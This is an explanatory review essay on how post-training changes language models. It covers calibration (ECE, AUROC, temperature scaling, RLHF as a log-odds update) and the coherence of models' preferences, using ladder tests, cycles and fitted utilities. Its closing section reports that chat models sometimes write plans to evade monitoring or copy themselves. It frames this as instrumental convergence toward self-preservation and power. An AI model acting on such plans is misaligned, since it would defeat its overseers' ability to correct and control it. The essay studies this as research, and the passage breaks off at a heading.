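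ECE = Σ (|B_m|/N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 75% in the first bin and 60% in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the questions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 points.

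A model can have a low ECE even if its answers are no better than chance. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, point out that a model giving 25% to each of four options is perfectly calibrated if the correct answers are spread evenly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE depends on the choice of bins. They also describe AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 at chance.

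AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so sharpening can't change it on two-option questions. With more options, sharpening can change it somewhat, because how much the leading option gains depends on how the remaining probability is split among the others. A large fall in AUROC after tuning is still a reason to suspect that tuning did more than sharpen the probabilities.

### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

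In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and worked examples in the prompt improved it further. But calibration was sensitive to format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse, even in the largest model.

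Kadavath and colleagues also tested RLHF versions of these models in what they called a quick experiment. The RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5, which turns a probability of 97% into 80%, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. We would expect this result if RLHF had done little more than multiply the log-odds by about 2.5. The researchers noted a similar pattern in earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

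Two models can both be right 80% of the time when they are 80% confident and still give different answers to many questions, so good calibration after a temperature change doesn't prove that the base and tuned models agree.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, and post-training made the match significantly worse. OpenAI reported no temperature correction, so the result doesn't show whether sharpening was the cause. The base and RLHF models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Sharpening alone would leave accuracy unchanged because it never changes the leading option, but the models could also have reached the same average by getting different questions right.

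Few comparable figures exist for newer frontier models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

### Which training stage does the harm

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied pretraining and tuning separately. For pretraining, they used Pythia, eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same data in the same order. Larger models were better calibrated, especially on facts. On MMLU, however, every model was barely more accurate than chance, and the larger ones had lower expected calibration error because they were less confident.

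Some of the apparent effect of model size on calibration may come from the use of lettered answer options, which small base models handle badly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead grouped free-text answers by meaning. By this measure, calibration in base models depended little on size, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Base models became poorly calibrated when asked to reason before answering mathematics questions, so a fair comparison with chat models also has to treat reasoning the same way for both.

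Zhu and colleagues studied the tuning stage only on LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, and more so with more passes through the data. Alpaca, a GPT-generated dataset, did more harm than conversations written by volunteers. They then applied PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, to the Alpaca-tuned model and found no significant further harm.

That last result doesn't show what a full RLHF run would do to a well-calibrated model. The PPO run used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, and Zhu and colleagues had found that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning. The model was also already poorly calibrated before PPO began.

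Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) found in *SuperHF* that the effect of RLHF on calibration depended on the starting model. They measured the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU, again in models built from LLaMA-7B. RLHF lowered it from 0.0212 to 0.0162 when training started from LLaMA itself, but raised it from 0.0081 to 0.0102 when training started from an instruction-tuned version. The square roots of these figures give a typical gap that fell from about 15 points to 13 in the first case and rose from about 9 to 10 in the second.

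The improvement over LLaMA is poor evidence that RLHF helps calibration, since that run didn't significantly raise the reward it was supposed to maximize. The larger difference is between LLaMA and its instruction-tuned version, and it conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' main finding, though the two studies may be compatible. Zhu and colleagues also saw better MMLU calibration after one pass of training on the volunteers' conversations, possibly because the model had become better at following the question format, but the benefit disappeared with further training.

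The choice of algorithm also mattered. Mukobi and colleagues proposed replacing PPO with supervised training on the model's own highest-scoring answers, plus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Applied to the instruction-tuned model, this method reduced the error to 0.0050, while PPO increased it.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, did find harm from PPO, but they used a different measure, asking models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. Supervised fine-tuned models used a range of scores, while versions further trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones. PPO generally raised accuracy but worsened ECE and AUROC. The 0-to-10 scale could cause some of the fall in AUROC, because a model that answers "9" or "10" to nearly everything gives many right and wrong answers the same score.

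Leng and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the reward models. When they attached a high or low confidence score to otherwise identical answers, the reward models consistently favored the high score, even on answers that people had rejected. Correcting the reward reduced the overconfidence. Because they started from supervised fine-tuned models, they did not test the step from base model to supervised fine-tuning. A model's stated confidence can also be poorly calibrated while its token probabilities are well calibrated.

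### Results on newer models

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) varied both model size and training method. The table shows percentage calibration errors for Qwen3 models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test from the same domain as the training data. The errors were measured with a variant of ECE that covers every answer option. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which scores several answers to each question against one another.

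| Parameters | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 11.56 | 3.57 | 9.11 |
| 4 billion | 7.82 | 3.75 | 6.50 |
| 8 billion | 6.42 | 2.41 | 5.60 |

Both methods reduced the error at every size, SFT by much more. SFT reduced it by 8.0 points in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest, perhaps because the smallest had more error to remove. The study calls the starting models "base", but Qwen's developers use names like Qwen3-8B for post-trained models and add "Base" for pretrained ones, so the first column may describe chat models.

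Other studies found worse calibration after reinforcement learning. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO raised a measure of overconfidence on competition questions from 0.312 to 0.362. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training on checkable tasks improved accuracy but worsened ECE outside the training domain. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with several methods and found that calibration was good after SFT but worse after reinforcement learning or DPO.

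The training objectives help explain this. SFT on questions with known answers heavily penalizes a model for putting high probability on a wrong option, so it favors probabilities that match the model's actual uncertainty. A reward for correctness is the same whether the model gave its answer a 55% or a 99% chance. SFT on general conversation isn't tied to whether an answer is right, which could be why Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning did harm. The result depends on both the data and the objective, so the name of the stage isn't enough to predict it.

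### What one temperature leaves unrepaired

Xiao and colleagues tested a single temperature on four models trained with RLHF or DPO. They also fine-tuned the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on held-out questions from the same datasets.

| Model | After RLHF or DPO | With one temperature | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
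| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Rescaling the models' probabilities with a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error. On a separate set of science questions, it removed 74% in Vicuna but 12% in Olmo 2. These models are unusually bad cases, since the researchers picked them for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model, which was reasonably well calibrated. The fine-tuning results don't measure how much of the base model's calibration was recoverable, because the fine-tuning also taught the models about the subjects.

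Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, got better results by predicting a separate temperature for each token. This suggests that RLHF sharpens some probabilities more than others. But uneven sharpening doesn't change which option in a pair is more likely, even if tuning multiplies one pair's log-odds by 2 and another's by 6.

Raising the temperature also can't show whether RLHF created a preference or strengthened an existing one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that RLHF models still favored confident phrases over hedged ones at the highest temperatures tried. But a higher temperature only weakens a preference, so this one would have persisted either way. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with the checkpoint from before RLHF.

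### Wording and uncertainty in Llama 2

Comparing the base and chat versions of the same model provides better evidence. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked both versions of Llama 2 7B questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, sampling 12 answers to each question. They used the variation in meaning among the answers to predict which ones were wrong. This worked better for the base model, with an AUROC of 87.5% against 79.2% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 77.8% against 68.1% on Natural Questions.

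Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases raised the chat model's scores to 83.6% and 73.1% but hardly changed the base model's. Paraphrasing also accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. On Natural Questions, with three wordings and four answers to each, it accounted for 36.5% of the variation in the chat model and 32.0% in the base model. The expected figure for a model that ignores wording is 25%. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training may make a model depend too much on the exact words of a question.

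Sharpening could produce much of this by itself. If a model gives its favorite answer 80% of the time, 12 samples all agree about 7% of the time. If sharpening multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, the favorite's probability rises to 97% and all 12 samples agree 69% of the time. Many right and wrong answers then show no variation across samples, so variation can no longer separate them, even though the order of the underlying probabilities hasn't changed. When a model is almost evenly split between two answers, sharpening would also magnify small effects of wording, as it may have done with misspellings in the Llama 2 chat models.

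Reading the probabilities directly avoids the problem with samples. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) did this for Llama-70B and found that RLHF generally worsened calibration, as measured by ECE or AUC. AUC here means the model's accuracy when only its most confident answers are kept, averaged over every fraction that could be kept. Unlike AUROC, it can fall just because the model gets more answers wrong, so this result doesn't show whether RLHF changed how the model ranks its answers by confidence.

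### What RLHF does to a 60/40 split

The mathematics of RLHF shows when it would only sharpen. Training raises the average reward r while a penalty keeps the model's distribution π close to that of its starting checkpoint, π_ref. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets its weight. The model maximizes

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

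To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Mukobi and colleagues describe this result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

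With two answers, Z cancels:

new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A + (r_A − r_B)/β.

Suppose the starting model splits 60/40 in favor of A, the reward for A is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the initial odds of 1.5 to 1 by e² ≈ 7.39, giving 11.1 to 1, or about 92/8. If the reward for B is higher by 1 instead, the odds fall to 0.2 to 1, or about 17/83.

RLHF therefore adds to the log-odds, whereas sharpening multiplies them. The two are equivalent only if the reward gaps are proportional to the log-odds the model already had. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) creates this case by using the model's own log-probabilities as the reward. With r = ln π_ref, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so every log-odds grows by the same factor and the model learns nothing new about which answer is better.

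Human ratings can have the same effect. A reward model's gap between two answers estimates the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is 0.41. With β = 0.5, tuning would then move a model that starts at 60/40 to 77/23, although it already agreed with the raters. Xiao and colleagues call this kind of exaggeration preference collapse, and argue that it spreads to multiple-choice questions outside the preference data. But if 60% of raters prefer B, the same calculation reverses the model's preference, from 60/40 to 40/60.

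Real reward models don't always give higher scores to the responses the starting model favors. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined one that gave confident phrases an average score of 0.818 and hedged phrases −1.855, a gap of 2.67. If we assume β = 0.5, a model that initially chose the confident phrase over the hedged one 10% of the time would choose it 96% of the time at the optimum, whereas sharpening alone could only have lowered the 10%.

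The formula is only a rough guide to how preferences about kayaks or poverty rates change. Training usually stops before the optimum, and it rewards whole responses, few of which concern such choices. The starting checkpoint is also normally an SFT model, so the formula leaves out any changes that SFT made to the base model.

### Fewer cycles with the same ranking

The measured cycle rate, like held-out accuracy, can improve simply because a model becomes more decisive. Suppose a base model has a fixed ranking of outcomes but chooses the better one in each pair only 55% of the time. A researcher who takes 11 answers per pair and records the majority will get the wrong preference about 37% of the time. If tuning multiplies the log-odds by 11, the 55% becomes 90% and the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

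These errors produce cycles. If each of three pairs has the same chance w of a wrong majority, the recorded choices form a cycle with probability w(1 − w).

| Probability of choosing the better outcome | Wrong majority in 11 answers | Sets of three recorded as cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 37% | 23% |
| 70% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

As the choice probabilities become more extreme, the recorded cycle rate falls from nearly 25%, the rate coin flips would produce, to almost zero, even though the ranking stays the same. The low cycle rates that researchers report for capable chat models could therefore partly reflect more extreme probabilities.

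However, sharpening makes real cycles easier to detect. If the base model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 55%, the same method would record a cycle about 30% of the time, not much more than the 23% for a model with transitive preferences. If tuning sharpened each preference to 90%, the method would record the cycle 99.9% of the time. A very low cycle rate in the chat model is therefore good evidence that its preferences are transitive. If tuning only sharpened probabilities, the base model's preferences were transitive too, but noise in its answers hid this.

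Sampling more answers would reduce the noise, but for a 55% preference, it takes about 270 answers per pair to bring the chance of a wrong majority below 5%. Reading the option probabilities takes less compute and removes the sampling error, though not the order bias.

### What would show that tuning reorders preferences

The most direct test is to give a base model and the chat model tuned from it the same comparisons, in both option orders, and plot the chat model's log-odds against the base model's. Uniform sharpening would put the points on a straight line through zero with a slope above 1. Uneven sharpening would scatter the points but leave the preferred option in each comparison the same. If the base model preferred A by 70/30 and the chat model preferred B by 80/20, neither kind of sharpening could explain the reversal.

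Reversals near an even split are weak evidence that tuning changed a preference, because rewording the question can cause them in a single model. Researchers would need to show that the base and chat models disagree more often than the base model disagrees with itself across paraphrases. They would also need to use the same prompt for both models, because a chat template might elicit a different persona. Testing the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint as well would show whether any reversals appeared before preference training.

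A base model sharpened until it is as decisive as its chat model would be a useful control for preference cycles and sensitivity to wording, similar to the adjustment suggested for Moore and colleagues' data. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses a similar control for task performance, comparing models trained toward a sharpened version of the base distribution with models trained on task rewards. For longer answers, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) offers a way to fine-tune a model toward its own sharpened distribution.

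The existing evidence on values doesn't settle whether tuning changes preferences or only sharpens probabilities. In the Qwen2.5-32B framing test, the tuned model was more critical of power and more supportive of universalism than its base model, but the base model already leaned the same way on both, as we would expect from sharpening. Tuned models' narrower survey answers are ambiguous for the same reason. Their shift to the left would count as reordering only if the base models leaned right or favored different answers on the same questions. Average scores near zero can't show that.

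Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would distinguish between two explanations of the trend in chat models. If mainly the slope of the line changed with size, tuning would be making larger models more decisive about rankings they already had. If the number of firm reversals grew with size, tuning would be changing more of the larger models' preferences.

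## Whether a good utility fit shows coherent values

Utility scores can predict most of a model's choices even if the model has no stable ranking of outcomes it values about equally. Suppose a model sorts 500 outcomes into ten ranked groups of 50. It always prefers an outcome from a higher group, but chooses at random between outcomes in the same group. Only about 10% of pairs come from the same group, so fitted scores would predict about 95% of the model's preferences. Preference cycles would also be rare, because all three outcomes in a cycle would have to come from one group. About 0.9% of random sets of three do, and a quarter of those would form cycles, or 0.24% of all sets. This hypothetical model would do better on both measures than GPT-4o did in *Utility Engineering*.

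### Improving one outcome in small steps

*Incoherent Values?* tests for contradictions in a model's preferences by making one outcome gradually better. If a model chooses to make someone happy for ten minutes rather than save an alligator, it should make the same choice when the happiness is greater.

The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6, a chat model from Anthropic, write three worse and three better versions of each. In one of these seven-step ladders, the fourth step is the original statement, "A human is happy for ten minutes". The first step describes a faint flicker of contentment, and the seventh describes a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. The researchers left out outcomes that differ only in amount, such as sums of money.

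The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check 146 ladders. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 agreed with its order in at least 95% of paired comparisons and ranked all seven steps exactly as intended. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Just nine ladders clearly passed this check, and the researchers dropped only those that clearly failed it. At least 91 of the final 100 were therefore inconclusive, and some of their steps may change more than one property.

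Each model compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 fixed statements, answering ten times in each order. A ladder and a fixed statement together give a curve of seven win rates, which passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇,

where p₁ is the share of answers that favor the worst step over the fixed statement and p₇ the share that favor the best. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves.

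On average, models identified the better of two steps from the same ladder with 97% accuracy, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. A presentation of *Incoherent Values?* gives an example from the chat version of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from Z.ai. As a person's happiness increased, the model's preference for it over saving an alligator fell twice, including at the last step, from happiness equal to the person's best moments to happiness beyond them.

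The test is strict. If the six steps were independent, a model that got each step right 92% of the time would pass about 60% of curves.

### The GLM-4.5 pair

GLM-4.5 is the only model in the study with a base checkpoint, so it provides the only matched pair. The table compares the base model with the chat model answering without reasoning.

| Measure | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that never fall | 10.1% | 79.5% |
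| Fit of the closest curve that never reverses (isotonic R²) | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a statistically significant rise | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| Ladders whose order helps predict held-out choices | 99% | 98% |

Post-training made the model almost eight times as consistent by the first measure, but the base model did slightly better on the other three. Among the 16 model configurations, the base model had the second-highest fit, the second-highest rate of significant rises, and the highest result on the third, 99%.

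A difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap in the first row, though this is an inference from the paper's description of its methods, not a point the paper makes. The researchers sampled the chat models' answers at a temperature of zero, where a model almost always gives its most probable answer. The chat models' win rates were therefore mostly near 0 or 1, with many exact ties between neighboring steps, and ties pass the test. For the base model, the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters, which almost never tie, so a dip of 0.01 is enough to make a curve fail.

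The invented curves below show the effect, assuming the order of the options makes no difference in the first two rows.

| Model and scoring | Win rates from worst step to best | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak leanings, scored by probability | 0.30, 0.36, 0.43, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.70 | Fails |
| The same leanings, scored by answers at temperature zero | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Passes |
| Always answers "A", scored by answers in both orders | 0.5 at every step | Passes |

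Ties also make the test much easier to pass by chance. A base model whose seven probabilities came in random order would pass on one curve in 5,040, while a chat model whose win rates were randomly 0 or 1 would pass on one in 16. GLM-4.5 base passed on about one in ten, roughly 500 times the rate for a random order.

The published averages also suggest that the base model's dips were small, and smaller than the chat model's, although it failed more often. A curve that passes has an isotonic R² of exactly 1, so the average R² of the failing curves can be calculated from the figures in the table. If the software scores completely flat curves, whose R² is undefined, as 1, that average is about 0.96 for the base model and 0.79 for the chat model.

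An appendix to the paper offers a different explanation, that the base model's preferences have a strong trend in the wrong direction. The isotonic measure would allow this, since it accepts both rising and falling curves. But the test for a significant trend counts only rises, and 87.4% of the base model's curves passed it. The exact figure is uncertain because the test needs individual answers, and the paper doesn't explain how the test was applied to a model scored by probabilities.

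Some of the 69-point gap may still be real. Predictions of held-out choices were less accurate for the base model (AUROC 0.794) than for the chat model (0.942). The base model's lower decisiveness probably explains much of this difference. Shuffling the ladder's steps lowered the AUROC to 0.592 for the base model and 0.698 for the chat model, so the true order added 0.20 and 0.24 respectively.

Other features of the study may have favored the chat model. The base model received a chat-style instruction to answer only "A" or "B", with no worked examples. Chat models also wrote and selected the ladders, so the steps follow an order that chat models accept. The researchers lacked the computing hardware to check whether the base model accepts that order too. Scoring both models by their option probabilities and ignoring dips smaller than, say, 0.05 would make the comparison much fairer.

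The presentation describes the GLM-4.5 result as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many characters, from which post-training selects. But if every character likes each step at least as much as the last, a fixed mixture of them can't produce a dip. The proportions would have to change with the wording of the steps, which can lower the average even if every character's preferences are coherent.

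### Model size and reasoning in GPT-5.4

*Incoherent Values?* also tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, all post-trained, with and without reasoning. The table shows the share of their curves that passed.

| | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| With reasoning | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |

Mini, the middle size, did best in both rows. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the smaller model more coherent, but they did not test this. Comparisons across model families don't show a clear benefit from size either. Llama 3.1 8B and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral passed 60.0% and 58.2% of curves without reasoning, about the same as the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

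The scoring difference that affects GLM-4.5 base can't explain Nano's 25.3%, because the researchers scored Nano by its answers, as they did the other chat models. Nano's failing curves had an average isotonic R² of about 0.80, so their dips were large.

Reasoning raised the pass rate by 32.9 points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for Standard, which almost closed Standard's 16-point lead over Nano. A study of scale could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on whether the models reason before answering. Some of the gain may come from curves that became flat. In all three models, the share of curves with a significant rise fell by 9 to 12 points when reasoning was on. A flat curve can be coherent, since a model may consistently rank a life above any amount of happiness, but it gives little evidence that the model detected the improvement. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest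 pass rate, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly, so at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant rise.

Reasoning doesn't reliably remove contradictions. Outside the GPT-5.4 family, it made less difference. It raised the pass rate by 4.1 points in Opus 4.6 and 2.1 in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and lowered it by 8.8 in the GLM-4.5 chat model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that four small chat models showed more position bias in investment choices when asked to explain their reasoning before choosing.

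Pass rates also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of curves about life and species but only 38% about personal freedom and 40% about religion. The researchers attribute this to disagreement in the training data. Moore and colleagues similarly suspected that tuning data caused uneven answers across topics. But the religion rate comes from a single ladder and the personal-freedom rate from three, so a few badly written steps could explain why both are low.

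### Several rankings in one model

A chat model might also contradict itself because it switches between rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with 50 items in each of four areas. Seven models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the letters used as labels.

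Their test checks a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. Any model that adds independent noise of the same kind to one fixed set of scores obeys this rule. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many violations sampling error would produce and found more than that in nearly every case. The excess remained when they analyzed each combination of wording and order separately. In the car dilemmas, the average shortfall beyond chance ranged from about 3 percentage points in GPT-OSS 20B to 9 in OLMo 3 7B.

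This result does not rule out the Thurstonian model that *Utility Engineering* fitted, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 2, 0.3 and 0.4. The model predicts that A will be chosen over B 60% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C only 69%. These choices break the rule while following a single ranking. Cycles are stronger evidence, since no set of scores can produce them. Chawla and colleagues report one in GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

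To explain such results, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

P(i over j) = Σ wₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₖᵢ − θₖⱼ)].

The model uses ranking k with probability wₖ. It then chooses at random with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses according to that ranking's scores θ, using the same function σ as an RLHF reward model. This usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.4 for OLMo 3 7B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human respondents. The method became less reliable at five rankings in tests on artificial data, so the highest figures are doubtful.

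A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B also had an effective number of rankings of 4.9 for city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret the factual results as confusion about particular items and the moral ones as plural values, but the choices alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The mixture of rankings also doesn't explain some contradictions. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking for the car dilemmas but broke the transitivity rule more often than chance would predict.

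Chawla and colleagues suggest that multiple rankings come from pretraining on text by millions of authors and from tuning on feedback from many raters. All seven of their models were instruction-tuned or reasoning models, so they could not separate the two causes. If post-training makes a model write as one character, the chat version should have fewer rankings than the base version. The OLMo 3 checkpoints would be convenient for testing this.

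### Consistency on easy and close choices

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gave twelve models a choice between investments with stated expected returns and risks. Every model consistently preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Eleven scored above 0.95 for transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, below the minimum of 0.957 stated in the paper's text.

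The models did much worse on two tests of whether they ignored irrelevant details. When both options were the same investment, most models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter. When the researchers added a third investment that was worse than both originals, the odds between the original two often changed. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

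That last comparison is misleading because the models differ in decisiveness. If D is the change in the log-odds, the index is 2/(1 + e^|D|). If each score is treated as coming from a single typical comparison, the odds changed by a factor of about 15 in Gemma and 1.2 in Llama. But Gemma responded about 38 times as strongly to differences in the investments' value. Relative to the strength of each model's preferences, the log-odds changed more than twice as much in Llama as in Gemma. The index gives decisive models lower scores. In the ladder test, by contrast, a base model did worse because of small dips that would have been hidden in a more decisive model.

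Position mattered most when the options were close in value. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to the seven open-weight models. Position decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one investment was clearly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between investments that the fitted utilities rated equal. The invented model with ten groups is similar, in that its choices are orderly except between outcomes of similar value. GPT-4o also tended to answer "A" when the money and the car were worth about the same to it.

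The paper's fine-tuning experiment shows that training can give a model a utility function. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each to match choice probabilities calculated from a chosen level of risk aversion. On new investment pairs, their fitted risk aversion was 0.000087 and 0.00456, against targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. They also became almost equally likely to choose either of two identical investments. However, the training directly penalized order bias and cycles, so the result does not show that ordinary post-training has the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a chat model, as were the other models in the study.

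### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A consistent ranking might still have no influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with the seven chat models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged pairs of pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

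More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is compatible with no effect. The win rate did not rise when the difference in utility was larger or when the models reasoned before writing essays. Pieces written after an appeal to make a strong effort won 76.8% of their comparisons, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell.

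The promised outcomes had some effect on the models' work. When a win would fund something harmful, their work beat pieces written with no outcome at stake only 40.5% of the time. The researchers chose harms that developers probably train models to avoid, so safety training may explain this effect.

Writing quality may be a poor measure of a chat model's preferences. Developers reward assistants for doing good work whatever the stakes, and an assistant that always tries equally hard would produce this null result even if it cared about the outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, though, models' preferences did determine which task they started. The incentive study is therefore evidence against fitted utilities acting as general motives, but not against every link between preferences and behavior. Because it didn't test a base model, it also can't show whether post-training removed such a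 link or the link never existed.

### What a noisy or partial ranking can still predict

Defenders of the utility approach can accept most of these findings. They only need to claim that one set of scores predicts a model's choices much better than chance, even if the model sometimes contradicts itself. The ladder study supports this claim. Knowing a statement's position on its ladder helped predict held-out choices in about 95% of cases, and the average AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when the researchers shuffled the steps. A good fit also isn't automatic, since the random program in *Utility Engineering* scored only 50.3%.

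Models also do very well when the improvement is a plain number. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, many outcomes described saving some number of people from a given country or animals of a given species. Within each country or species, the correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998. The ladder study excluded outcomes of this kind, so its lower scores may partly reflect the difficulty of ranking descriptions of happiness or freedom. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because a fitted utility combines many choices and smooths out the dips that the ladder test counts.

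Noise can make a coherent ranking fail a strict test. Suppose a model chooses one step of a ladder 50% of the time and the next, better step 55% of the time. With 20 independent answers for each, the better step would be chosen less often than the worse one about 32% of the time. Noise is a weaker explanation for the dips of the chat models in the ladder study, because their answers at temperature zero hardly varied. Those dips are more likely to be stable reactions to wording, which a single score with random noise added does not describe.

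Another defense is that the model ranks only some outcomes against each other. A person who can't say whether a career in law is better than one in music may still be undecided when the law firm adds $100 to the salary. Their preferences are incomplete but not contradictory. A model forced to answer "A" or "B" can't express this indecision, and its arbitrary choices between outcomes it cannot rank would appear as dips and cycles. *Utility Engineering* assumes that a model can compare any two outcomes, so accepting this defense means giving up part of the original claim. The scores would describe the model's clear preferences, but their order for the other pairs would be arbitrary.

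GLM-4.5 base's choices fit a noisy ranking well. They followed the order of almost every ladder, but were much less decisive than the chat model's. If that result holds when researchers score both versions the same way, pretraining produced much of the ordering, and post-training mainly made the choices firmer. One pair of models at one size cannot show whether the same is true of smaller models.

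## Whether statements about self-preservation and power come from pretraining or tuning

Some safety researchers expect capable AI systems to avoid shutdown and gather resources because both help with almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. Chat models sometimes write plans to evade monitoring or copy themselves, but science fiction and safety essays in the pretraining text could explain this as easily as post-training. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing base and tuned versions of the same model, preferably at more than one size.

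*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) came closest to the two-by-two design. It tested Base, Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion parameters.

### Opposed instructions in six Qwen3 models

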